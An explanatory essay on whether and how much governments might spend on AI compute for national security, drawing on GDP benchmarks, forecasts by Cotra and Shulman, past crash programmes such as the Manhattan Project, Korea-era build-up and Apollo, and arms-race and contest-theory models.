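# National security and the funding of AI compute: what governments would spend and what they would give up

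## What the question asks and how it is measured

Governments have long paid for new weapons through taxes and borrowing, and since 1942 the United States has several times spent unusually large sums on a single technology because it feared that a rival would develop it first. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, could become the next case. Training these models takes enormous numbers of computer chips and a great deal of electricity, and private companies have so far paid for most of it. A government that came to see the models as a source of military power might take over part of that spending or greatly increase it. The money, electricity and skilled workers might then come from the rest of the armed forces, including their ships, ammunition and supply lines.

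There are three separate questions: whether governments would spend this way if they became alarmed, whether they are doing so now, and whether it would be wise. A person can expect a crash programme and still think it a mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a US government AI project would be under way within a few years, and he labelled the prediction descriptive, not normative. Past military spending and the incentives created by rivalry bear on what governments would do, and current budgets show what they are doing. Whether the spending would be wise depends on how much military strength a given amount of AI adds, compared with the shells or ships that the same money could buy.

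### Terms

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they deliver. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A good AI chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days deliver roughly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

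Training builds a model from data. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives the example of speech recognition, where a model repeats the task millions of times until it reliably turns speech into text. Bigger models and harder tasks cost more to train. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to transcribe an intercepted radio call. Training has to be paid for before the model is of any use. Inference costs grow with use, so an army that came to depend on a model would go on paying for compute long after training had ended.

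*Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines US GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labour and property located in the United States. Share of GDP is yearly spending divided by yearly GDP. It makes a wartime project of the 1940s comparable with a data centre of 2026 because, unlike raw dollars, it accounts for the inflation and economic growth between them. The defence burden is military spending as a share of GDP. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence and has a GDP of about $33 trillion, so its defence burden is about 3%.

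Conventional capacity means non-nuclear forces and whatever sustains them, including artillery shells and the factories that fill them with explosive. Logistics is the work of moving, supplying, fuelling and repairing forces, such as sending those shells across the Pacific by cargo ship.

The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of the best alternative its user gives up. If an electrician spends a year wiring a data centre and would otherwise have wired a submarine yard, the opportunity cost is the value of the year's work on the yard, whatever the data centre's owner paid in wages. If the electrician would otherwise have been out of work, the yard loses nothing. Budgets include the wage but not the lost work, which is a large part of why people can disagree about what the same programme costs.

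### The yardstick in dollars

FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put US GDP in the second quarter of 2026 at $32,475 billion, the total for a full year at that quarter's pace. In the third quarter, GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, or about 1.5% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That growth brought GDP to just under $33 trillion a year.

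| Share of US GDP | Dollars a year | Beside defence spending of about $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $33 billion | about one thirtieth |
| 1% | $330 billion | about one third |
| 5% | $1.65 trillion | more than one and a half times as much |

A programme costing 0.1% of GDP would fit inside the existing defence budget if something of the same size were cut. A programme costing 1% would take up a third of that budget or increase it by a third. A programme costing 5% would exceed the entire defence budget, so the government would have to raise taxes or borrow. These dollar amounts also change with GDP, which was $30.8 trillion for the whole of 2025. Since then, 1% of GDP has grown by more than $20 billion without any decision by Congress.

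A programme's spending as a share of GDP can differ from the share of American output it diverts, because some of the money buys imports. The economist James Hamilton made this point about private spending in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). AI investment was contributing a lot to growth, he wrote, but much of the money went on imported goods, so the net contribution was more modest. When an American buyer pays for a chip made in Taiwan, most of the workers and machines that might have made something else are abroad.

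Spending 1% of GDP on a training run is also different from spending it on a year's programme. Suppose, for illustration, that a run occupies a data centre for four months of a four-year working life. The run then accounts for a twelfth of the data centre's cost, so a $330 billion run implies nearly $4 trillion of equipment, about 12% of GDP, which somebody has to buy beforehand and find another use for afterwards. A ceiling on the cost of one run is a poor guide to the yearly budget of the programme around it, which would also pay for inference, staff and power.

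### Three meanings of "at the expense of"

Suppose a government decides to spend $330 billion a year on compute. It can keep total spending the same and cut other programs, such as highways, medical research or benefits. Anyone can find such cuts in the budget documents.

It can also leave every other line alone and raise taxes or borrow, in which case private consumption and investment come under pressure. The national accounts rest on an identity:

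GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is consumer spending, I private investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. If G rises by 1% of GDP and output does not grow to match, then C, I or X must fall, or M must rise, by the same amount in total. When the government borrows to fund the increase, this adjustment happens partly through interest rates. Hamilton expected housebuilding to suffer most from any tightening by the Federal Reserve, and a debt-financed compute programme that pushed rates up would probably hurt housebuilding too.

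Governments may also give up other military capacity, and the budget does not reliably show that loss. If Congress fixes total defence spending, money for data centres comes out of other programmes, such as missiles, and the budget shows the cut. But if Congress adds new money for data centres, they may still take electricians, transformers and chips from shipyards and missile plants, so a navy could end up with fewer ships despite a larger budget. Private companies can cause the same shortages without public money, so shortages at shipyards are not by themselves evidence of a strategic AI programme, meaning an AI effort that a state pays for or directs because it fears a military rival.

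### Where the question came from

The figure of 1% comes from an attempt to date the arrival of powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI: AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, in the summary that Cold Takes gives, was to estimate the cost of training a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and then to ask when that would become cheap enough for someone to go ahead. Put as a formula, the run becomes affordable in the first year *t* in which

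S(t) × H(t) ≥ F(t)

S is the number of dollars someone will spend on one run, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and F is the number of FLOP the run needs, which falls as algorithms improve.

Without a ceiling on S, spending in the formula could grow past what any country could pay. Cotra capped it at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP, by analogy with past megaprojects. A 2022 review of her report, which the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Manhattan Project* entry draws on, gave her projected spending as $1 billion by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, a doubling roughly every two years.

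The cap matters because S and H multiply. Spending ten times as much has the same effect as making chips ten times cheaper to run, which takes 3.3 doublings of chip efficiency. If efficiency doubles every two years, a government that raised spending tenfold would immediately gain between six and seven years of chip progress, provided it could get the chips.

The analogy behind the 1% cap could make it too high or too low. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.5% of GDP, so the cap already allows one training run twice the share that the whole bomb programme took at its height. But a multinational company draws revenue from the world economy, and 1% of world output is roughly four times 1% of American output. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with the predictions of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts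 on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reported that the two differed substantially on willingness to spend. Because two careful methods disagreed this much, the 1% is best read as a reasoned guess about politics.

In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused on how large the gain could be. Over a period in which computing became a million times cheaper, investment and labour in improving chips rose only 18-fold, or between four and five doublings of compute for each doubling of effort. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of researchers, so each round of progress supplies more labour than the next round needs. Shulman pointed out that factories already made tens of millions of advanced chips a year. If each did the work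 of 40 or more people, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

If a project of that kind turned out well, it would be worth as much as the whole economy, and 1% of GDP looks small by comparison. But funders have to pay for one training run at a time, each larger than the last, and each run has to look worth its price given the results of earlier runs. Shulman's own account gives funders one reason to hesitate. If another input that AI cannot provide holds up progress, the returns shrink.

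He also observed that spending on training had been doubling about every six months. Starting from $1 billion, spending would reach 1% of today's US GDP in a little over four years at that pace, compared with about seventeen years if it doubled every two years, as Cotra assumed. The two arguments therefore differ less on the upper limit of spending than on how soon spending would reach it.

Neither Cotra's forecast nor Shulman's argument depends on a military rival. Such a rival became part of official advice on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach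 artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. It specifically recommended funded multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating that would require suppliers to serve the project first.

The recommendation does not include a spending figure. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* took the phrase to imply three features: the US government starts the project, private AI resources such as compute are combined under it, and investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project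 or Apollo at their peaks. Only the first feature is clearly in the Commission's text. Contracts would not necessarily pool companies' chips, and without a spending figure, the project's share of GDP can't be compared with those of the earlier programs.

Some critics objected to the Manhattan Project as a model but not to the spending. Matt Chessen, a fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) for a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Secrecy would erode public trust, they wrote, and a militarised race would depend on building power stations and data centres quickly, which China does well. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP a year, so their proposal would differ from the Commission's in who runs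 the programme and what it buys, but barely in total spending.

Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020 as a precedent for sudden, large government spending, because Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of recognizing the threat of Covid-19. This is good evidence of how fast Congress can appropriate money but weaker evidence of how fast that money could produce compute, since households and firms could spend a relief payment the day it arrived, whereas a chip plant or a power station takes years to build.

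Aschenbrenner and those who agree with him expect urgency to lead governments to fund AI compute, whether or not the result is good. Others can answer that companies already pay and the state need not. The national accounts support at least the first part of that answer. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported that business investment in the AI build-out helped lift the estimate of growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. The freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter thinks the state should not join an AI race, and called the Commission's evidence for one "threadbare".

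## How past security scares turned into spending

In the United States, turning a security scare into spending has usually taken five steps. An event frightens the public or a few senior officials, they come to fear a particular rival, engineers propose a programme that can use a large sum, an agency takes charge of it, and Congress votes the funds. In several of the best-known cases, one of these steps was missing or came years late.

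### The atomic bomb

Fear of a German bomb led to very little spending at first. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about military uses of uranium, and the government set up a small exploratory committee. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), describes several not very productive years before optimistic calculations from Britain led officials to expand the work. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, and the Army Corps of Engineers took charge, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report.

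Congress never openly debated the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) reproduces the December 1942 letter in which Vannevar Bush, the scientist who oversaw the work, asked Roosevelt for secret funds. Bush wrote that having to defend the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and he feared that no committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. When members of Congress later asked what was using so many resources, officials sent them away. In February 1944, the congressional leadership gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check".

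Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, and its managers still could not be sure of having a weapon before the war ended. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through 1945 at $1.89 billion, nearly five times Bush's guess. Each increase went through without opposition, since hardly anyone in Congress was monitoring the spending.

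The Manhattan Project could absorb this much money because it was mostly construction. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein calculates that nearly three quarters of the money went to building plants and other one-off costs. Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made bomb fuel, received more than 80% of the money, and the Los Alamos laboratory received 4%. Nobody knew which method of making the fuel would work, so the Army paid for several at once: two very large uranium plants using different methods, a smaller one using a third, and reactors for plutonium.

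The Manhattan Project is seriously limited as evidence about AI because the United States was already at war. Defence took 37.9% of GDP in fiscal year 1944, and the bomb accounted for about 1% of that defence spending. By Brookings' figures, the bomb cost less than a third of what the country spent on tanks. Congress had already approved the money for the war, so Roosevelt only had to divert a little of it, along with some scarce materials. The fear behind the project also turned out to be wrong, since Germany never put the necessary resources into a production programme.

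### NSC-68 and the Korean War

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, far sooner than US officials had thought possible, and in October Mao Zedong proclaimed a communist state in China. In January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of national security policy, led by Paul Nitze of the State Department. That April, Nitze's group delivered NSC-68, which urged a rapid build-up of both nuclear and conventional forces, but the group had not worked out what this would cost.

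The plan stalled because Truman wanted to rein in defence spending and could pay for a build-up only by raising taxes or cutting something else. Nitze's group had recommended both higher taxes and less federal spending outside defence and foreign aid, as the extract in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War* shows. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, neither option appealed to Truman, who expected to run again in two years, and he called for another study. His memorandum ordering more work on programmes and costs appears in *Forging the Strategy of Containment*, a collection of the NSC-68 papers.

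On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and Truman sent troops. *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, treats the war as the reason Truman finally signed NSC-68. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, later said "Korea saved us". Historians still argue about that remark, but the yearly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003) clearly show how much spending changed.

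| Fiscal year | Defence outlays | Defence burden (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion | 5.0% |
| 1951 | $23.6 billion | 7.3% |
| 1952 | $46.1 billion | 13.2% |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion | 14.2% |
| 1955 | $42.7 billion | 10.8% |
| 1957 | $45.4 billion | 10.1% |
| 1960 | $48.1 billion | 9.3% |
| 1965 | $50.6 billion | 7.4% |

Fiscal year 1951 began on 1 July 1950, six days after the invasion of South Korea. The Treasury paid out $23.6 billion for defence that year. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the spending at $58 billion, against the $13 billion Truman had proposed, but that figure is probably what Congress made available. The services could spend much of it only after factories had delivered. Even in wartime, outlays did not triple until the second fiscal year.

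The fear also grew after the Korean War began. Late in 1950 a Chinese offensive surprised the American forces near the Manchurian border and drove them back, and Truman ordered a broad review of strategy. The Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* attributes the massive growth in American strength to the war. By 1953 the United States was paying for a long confrontation with the Soviet Union as well as for the fighting in Korea.

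Part of the room for the rise in defence spending came from spending on veterans, which happened to be falling as the Second World War receded. Total federal outlays rose from 14.0% of GDP in 1949 to 19.9% in 1953, according to the budget office's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*. That is a rise of about six points, while the defence burden rose by more than nine, so the rest of the budget shrank relative to the economy. The Census Bureau's figures imply that it also shrank in dollars, from about $29 billion in 1950 to $23 billion in 1953. Most of that fall came from spending on veterans, which dropped from $8.8 billion to $4.5 billion. A government that wanted to make a similar shift today might not have a large programme that was already shrinking.

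### Sputnik and Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The American public was frightened, and the rival was clear. But defence spending was 10.1% of GDP in fiscal 1957, 10.2% in 1958 and 9.3% by 1960, and the number of people in uniform fell from 2.8 million to 2.5 million over those three years. President Eisenhower, whose New Look policy relied on nuclear weapons to hold down costs, resisted pressure for a large military increase. Judging by these figures, he succeeded. Public fear was not enough to bring about a large increase while the president thought the existing forces adequate.

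Sputnik quickly led to the creation of NASA. The agency's staff considered a crewed Moon landing as early as 1959 and began concept studies in 1960, before anyone had agreed to pay for one. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and President Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon. NASA could say yes quickly because of those studies, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, and Congress decided to fund Apollo the same year. The Moon budget came three and a half years after Sputnik, and only after a second Soviet success and a change of president.

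Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. By Stine's figures, NASA had $4.5 billion that year and $3.0 billion of it went to Apollo. Some decline after that was natural, since designing and building a rocket costs more than flying it. But NASA's whole budget fell steeply too, and The Planetary Society calls the earlier level unsustainable. By 1970 Apollo was getting around $2 billion, according to Apollo11Space's *The True Cost of Reaching the Moon*, an enthusiasts' page with rounded figures. That was about 0.2% of GDP. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated that the programme had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

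Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current effort to return to the Moon, gives some idea of how much the race added to spending. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), Dreier puts the cost of Apollo through its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by the same point. Artemis started with half a century of experience that Apollo lacked, so urgency explains only part of the difference.

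### Why the published shares disagree

Published estimates of peak spending on these programmes range from 0.4% to 0.9% of GDP. For an AI programme today, that is a difference of about $165 billion a year. Most of the difference arises because the estimates use different spending and GDP figures.

| Published share | Spending counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 0.4% | One peak year | GDP in that year |
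| Manhattan Project, 0.9% | The whole project, about $2 billion | GDP in 1945 alone |
| Apollo, 0.4% | Apollo only, $3.0 billion | GDP in fiscal 1966 |
| Apollo, 0.7% or 0.8% | All of NASA, about $6 billion | GDP in 1966 |

The figure of 0.4% of GDP for both programmes comes from Stine. She gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which looks like a mistake. She also says the project took 1% of federal outlays at its peak, which would equal 0.4% of GDP only if outlays were about 40% of GDP. Outlays were near that level in 1944 and 1945 but fell to about 25% in 1946, after the war ended. Brookings gives 1944 as the project's year of highest spending, which fits.

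The 0.9% figure for the Manhattan Project appears in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a post on an investor's blog, in a table where each entry is supposed to be a single year's spending. But the table's $36 billion in 2025 dollars is about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, which is the cost of the entire project. That is 0.9% of 1945 GDP, which was about $220 billion. A peak of a little over half a percent is defensible if it is based only on the busiest months. At $100 million a month, a full year would have cost $1.2 billion, or just under 0.6% of 1944 GDP.

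Apollo's spending is easily confused with NASA's total budget. Epoch AI's figure of 0.8% of GDP is for all of NASA at Apollo's peak, not for Apollo alone. The 0.7% in *Just how much are we spending on AI?* is based on $59 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1966, so that is about $5.9 billion in 1966 dollars, twice what Apollo received. Both percentages also imply a larger NASA budget than Stine's $4.5 billion, which would be 0.6% of GDP, so the sources must also differ in how they count the agency's spending.

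Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on how much overhead they include. Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society arrives at $25.8 billion, of which $5.2 billion is ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Scaling the 1966 figure in the same proportion would bring Apollo's peak to around half a percent of GDP.

The 0.4% of GDP a year that Chessen and Martell use is peak spending. Each programme averaged about 0.2% a year over its lifetime. At today's GDP, the peak is worth about $130 billion a year and the average about $65 billion.

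### Money that did not buy the goal

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year attempt to build machine intelligence. Japan had become a rival by starting a national programme for advanced computers the year before, and DARPA had the authority and funds to compete. According to Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), DARPA spent about $100 million a year pursuing what people would now call AGI, but did not achieve it. Levin and Maas think DARPA had a very primitive understanding of what the goal involved and misjudged how near it was.

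In 1983, $100 million was about 0.003% of GDP, less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share, so the failure does not show what a very large programme would have achieved. But given the computers of the 1980s, it is hard to see what DARPA could have bought with a hundred times as much money.

Energy research in the 1970s is a better test of large-scale spending. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", and from 1975 to 1980 the government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average. The six-year total was $40 billion, nearly twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. But officials wanted energy that was secure, affordable and clean, and those aims sometimes conflicted. Stine concludes that energy research never had the clear, single goal that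 the bomb and Apollo had. It also had to produce technology that private buyers wanted, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, so did the funding.

An AI programme would share some of that trouble. There is no agreed test for having built AGI, comparable to the test detonation of an atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, and reject the idea of a "wonder weapon". If they are right, a programme might have many customers who want different things, as the energy programme did.

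### When money can speed up research

Levin and Maas offer a theory of why some crash programmes work. If a government had spent 4% or even 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, they argue, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem into tasks that engineers could work on. By 1942 scientists had identified those tasks, such as separating isotopes or shaping the explosive, and different teams could work on them at the same time.

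They call this property of a problem its surface area. When it is small, progress depends on a few difficult ideas that have to come in order, and hiring more people helps little. As it grows, extra funding speeds up progress. Once it is large enough for a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's to finish the job within several years, the field is on what they call the runway. They call the crash programme that follows a "runway sprint". A state that believes it is on the runway will assume that its rival can see the same thing, so it may start at once, even if it is unsure about the science.

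In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, Burnham and Fixler (2025) see the atomic bomb as the product of decades of open science rather than three years' work. Earlier, slower spending had created the opportunities for investment that existed in 1942.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field is nearing the runway:

- researchers can list the sub-problems whose solutions would add up to the goal;
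- they can estimate how much performance a given amount of compute, data or training time will buy;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent;
- there are several approaches to try in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments start to act as if the goal is close.

In 2020 they thought AI had most likely not reached the runway. Their main evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could have afforded it.

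That test now gives a different answer. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* lists yearly investment in data centres and chips of $140 billion at Microsoft, $92 billion at Google and $71 billion at Meta. Investors can be wrong, and much of this equipment serves existing customers, but companies do not spend about $300 billion a year on a problem that only a few geniuses can advance. Equipment matters enormously in AI, and developers can estimate roughly what more of it will do, which are two of the signs that were missing in 1983.

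Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that a national project spending $244 billion a year could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. About one year of that gain would come from putting the chips that companies already have under one organisation. Money helps less with steps that have to happen in sequence. Developers do smaller runs before a very large one to find out what will go wrong, and each takes time. Epoch AI thinks this may partly explain why training GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort than expected.

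AI therefore seems to meet the condition for compute, though less clearly for AGI itself. More money would bring a bigger training run sooner, but AGI may require more than that. Levin and Maas defined a sprint as a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, effectively beyond the means of the private sector. That made sense when the largest AI projects cost millions. As a share of GDP, the three companies' $303 billion is already more than double the Manhattan Project's peak, and ten times as much would be about 9% of US GDP. No government is likely to spend that much outside a major war. A government that started now would be adding to a sprint that private companies have already begun.

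### What urgency has paid for, and for how long

Outside a major war, urgency has only once pushed spending on a single technology to about half a percent of GDP, for a few years during Apollo. That happened after a second shock, when an agency was already working on the plans. A government AI programme at Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP would take about twice that share.

Broader military build-ups have raised spending further without a war of Korea's size. US defence spending rose from 4.7% of GDP in 1979 to 6.2% in 1985, amid renewed alarm about the Soviet Union. The same increase as a share of GDP would be about $500 billion a year today. But the money was spread across all the armed services, each with its own suppliers and supporters in Congress. A compute programme would need similar funding on its own, or would have to be included in a larger build-up.

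Funding for the crash programmes did not last long. Stine found that funding for the bomb, Apollo and energy research followed the same pattern, rising rapidly and then falling rapidly. After 1945 the bomb plants ran down, and the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s, according to Wellerstein. Apollo succeeded, but its funding was already falling before the first landing and ended once the objectives were complete.

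The Korean build-up lasted far longer than the war. The defence burden fell after 1953 but did not return to its 1950 level until 1977, partly because of Vietnam. The rivalry with the Soviet Union also continued, and the build-up had created standing forces that needed pay, fuel and spare parts every year. In 1960 the armed forces still had a million more people than in 1950.

The budget for a single very large AI training run might disappear soon after the run ended, as Apollo's did. Spending on inference would be much harder to cut once the armed forces relied on the model.

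## How rivalry raises what each side spends

A scare can start a build-up, and a rival can keep it going, because each side's new weapons give the other a reason to buy more. In Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations, states react to each other's arms almost automatically, while in contest theory they choose how much to spend on a prize only one of them can win.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the standard version for two countries with arms levels *x* and *y*:

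dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to the other country's arms. The term −*ax* is what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country already has to pay for, the harder it is to add more. The constant *g* is grievance, which would lead the country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. It is negative if the country is content. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for the second country.

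Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually adds *l/b* units in reply, and the first then adds *k/a* units for each of those, so one full round returns *kl/ab* of the original unit. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, each round is smaller than the last and arms settle at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If *kl* exceeds *ab*, each round is larger than the last and two countries with grievances go on arming without limit.

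For example, let *x* and *y* be military spending as a percentage of GDP, and let *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* all equal 1. If *k* and *l* are 0, so that neither country reacts to the other, each spends 1%. If they are 0.5, each spends 2%. At 0.9 each spends 10%, and from 1 upwards spending never settles. When *k* and *l* are close to 1, governments that react slightly more strongly to each other end up spending several times as much.

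Neither country has to be hostile for this to happen. When *kl* exceeds *ab*, even two contented countries will race if they start with enough arms. Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness", according to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University.

The notes also describe his test of the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which totalled £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. Treating the two alliances as alike, he found that the total grew each year by about 0.73 times its excess over £195 million. That makes *k* larger than *a*, so the race was unstable. The excess slightly more than doubled each year, from £4 million to £94 million. The fit is remarkably close, but it is based on only four points. Smith observes that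 pressures inside each country, such as its arms industry, could equally have caused this kind of growth without any reaction to the other side.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objected that the states in Richardson's equations make no choices. He built a model in which states decide in each period whether to arm and whether to attack. In this model, a build-up can stop once a sudden burst of arming by one side would no longer gain it enough to be worthwhile.

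### Spending to win a prize

Contest theory starts from choice. Two states compete for a prize worth *V*, and the first wins with probability

p = xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ)

where *x* and *y* are now what the two sides spend on the contest. The first state's expected gain is *pV − x*, so it keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For equal rivals, who spend the same amount, that happens when *rV/4x* = 1. Each therefore spends *rV/4*, as long as *r* is no more than 2. If the prize is worth 10% of GDP, the results are:

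| r | Each side spends | Each side's chance of winning | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25% of GDP | 50% | 3.75% of GDP |
| 1 | 2.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | nothing |

For the United States, 2.5% of GDP is about $825 billion. That covers the whole contest, so a government spreading it over five years would spend 0.5% of GDP a year, close to the Manhattan Project's peak. The odds stay even whatever the sum, because the two sides' efforts cancel out.

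The exponent *r* measures how much a lead in spending raises a side's chance of winning. A side that outspends its rival by 10% wins 52% of the time if *r* is 1 and 55% if it is 2. At an *r* of 10 it wins 72% of the time, and at 50 it almost always wins. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) associates values above 1 with conventional war and values below 1 with guerrilla war, where the poorer side does better than one would expect from its resources.

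People who think a small lead in AI would decide the contest, because the leading system would speed up work on its successor, are in effect assuming a very high *r*. Others may agree that the prize is enormous but expect rivals to copy any breakthrough within months, or expect progress to depend more on ideas than money. They are assuming a low *r* and should want a much smaller programme.

The formula stops working when *r* is above 2. At an *r* of 3, it would have each side spend 7.5% of GDP for an even chance of winning 10%, and either would do better to spend nothing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game*, showed that the contest still has a solution, in which each side randomizes its spending so that the other cannot predict it. On average, their combined spending never exceeds the prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) compares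 this kind of contest with the winner-take-all rule, under which the bigger spender always wins. Under that rule, two equal rivals each spend 5% of GDP on average, but the amount can range from almost nothing to almost 10%. So for a given prize, the belief that a tiny lead is decisive raises average spending only up to a point, and beyond that it mostly makes spending harder to predict.

Contest theory also differs from Richardson's model in that a country may give up when its rival surges ahead, which Richardson's countries never do. If *r* is 1, a state's best reply to a rival's spending *y* is √(Vy) − y. It should spend 2.5% of GDP if the rival spends 2.5%, about 2.1% if the rival spends 5%, and nothing if the rival spends 10%. A supporter of a crash programme could therefore hope that a rival facing that much spending would give up.

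### How strongly states have responded

Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, measured these reactions across 161 countries from 1960 to 1999, using five-year averages. They compared each country's military spending as a share of GDP with that of its neighbours, after allowing for wars, income, population, democracy and the risk of rebellion. When the neighbours' share was one percentage point higher, the country's own was 0.60 points higher. No other factor they tested had a clearer statistical link to military spending.

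Suppose every country in a region has the same reason to spend an extra 1% of GDP, and each then adds 0.60% of GDP for every 1% that the others each add. Spending in each country ends up higher by 1/(1 − 0.60), or 2.5% of GDP. Collier and Hoeffler call this the arms race multiplier. Their abstract describes it as the result of an increase by one country, but the formula assumes that all of them start with the same increase. If only one of two countries started with an increase of 1% of GDP, its spending would end up about 1.6% of GDP higher, and its neighbour's about 0.9% of GDP higher.

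A response of 0.60 is less than one for one, so in Richardson's terms spending in the average rivalry stabilises, though at a much higher level than either side would choose alone. The estimate is not very firm. When the two economists added foreign aid, which cut the sample from 563 observations to 382, the response rose to 0.73 and the multiplier to 3.7. They also point out that governments may copy their neighbours without fearing them.

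Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, in *Determining military expenditures*, also looked for arms-race effects across many countries, using data for 1988 to 2003. They were updating an earlier study by Dunne and Perlo-Freeman, and their results were broadly similar. But their estimates varied with the method, particularly between comparing different countries and following the same countries over time. A government deciding on an AI programme wants to know how its rival will react to a change. Comparing countries might not show this, because countries in tense regions may all have high budgets without responding much to each other from year to year.

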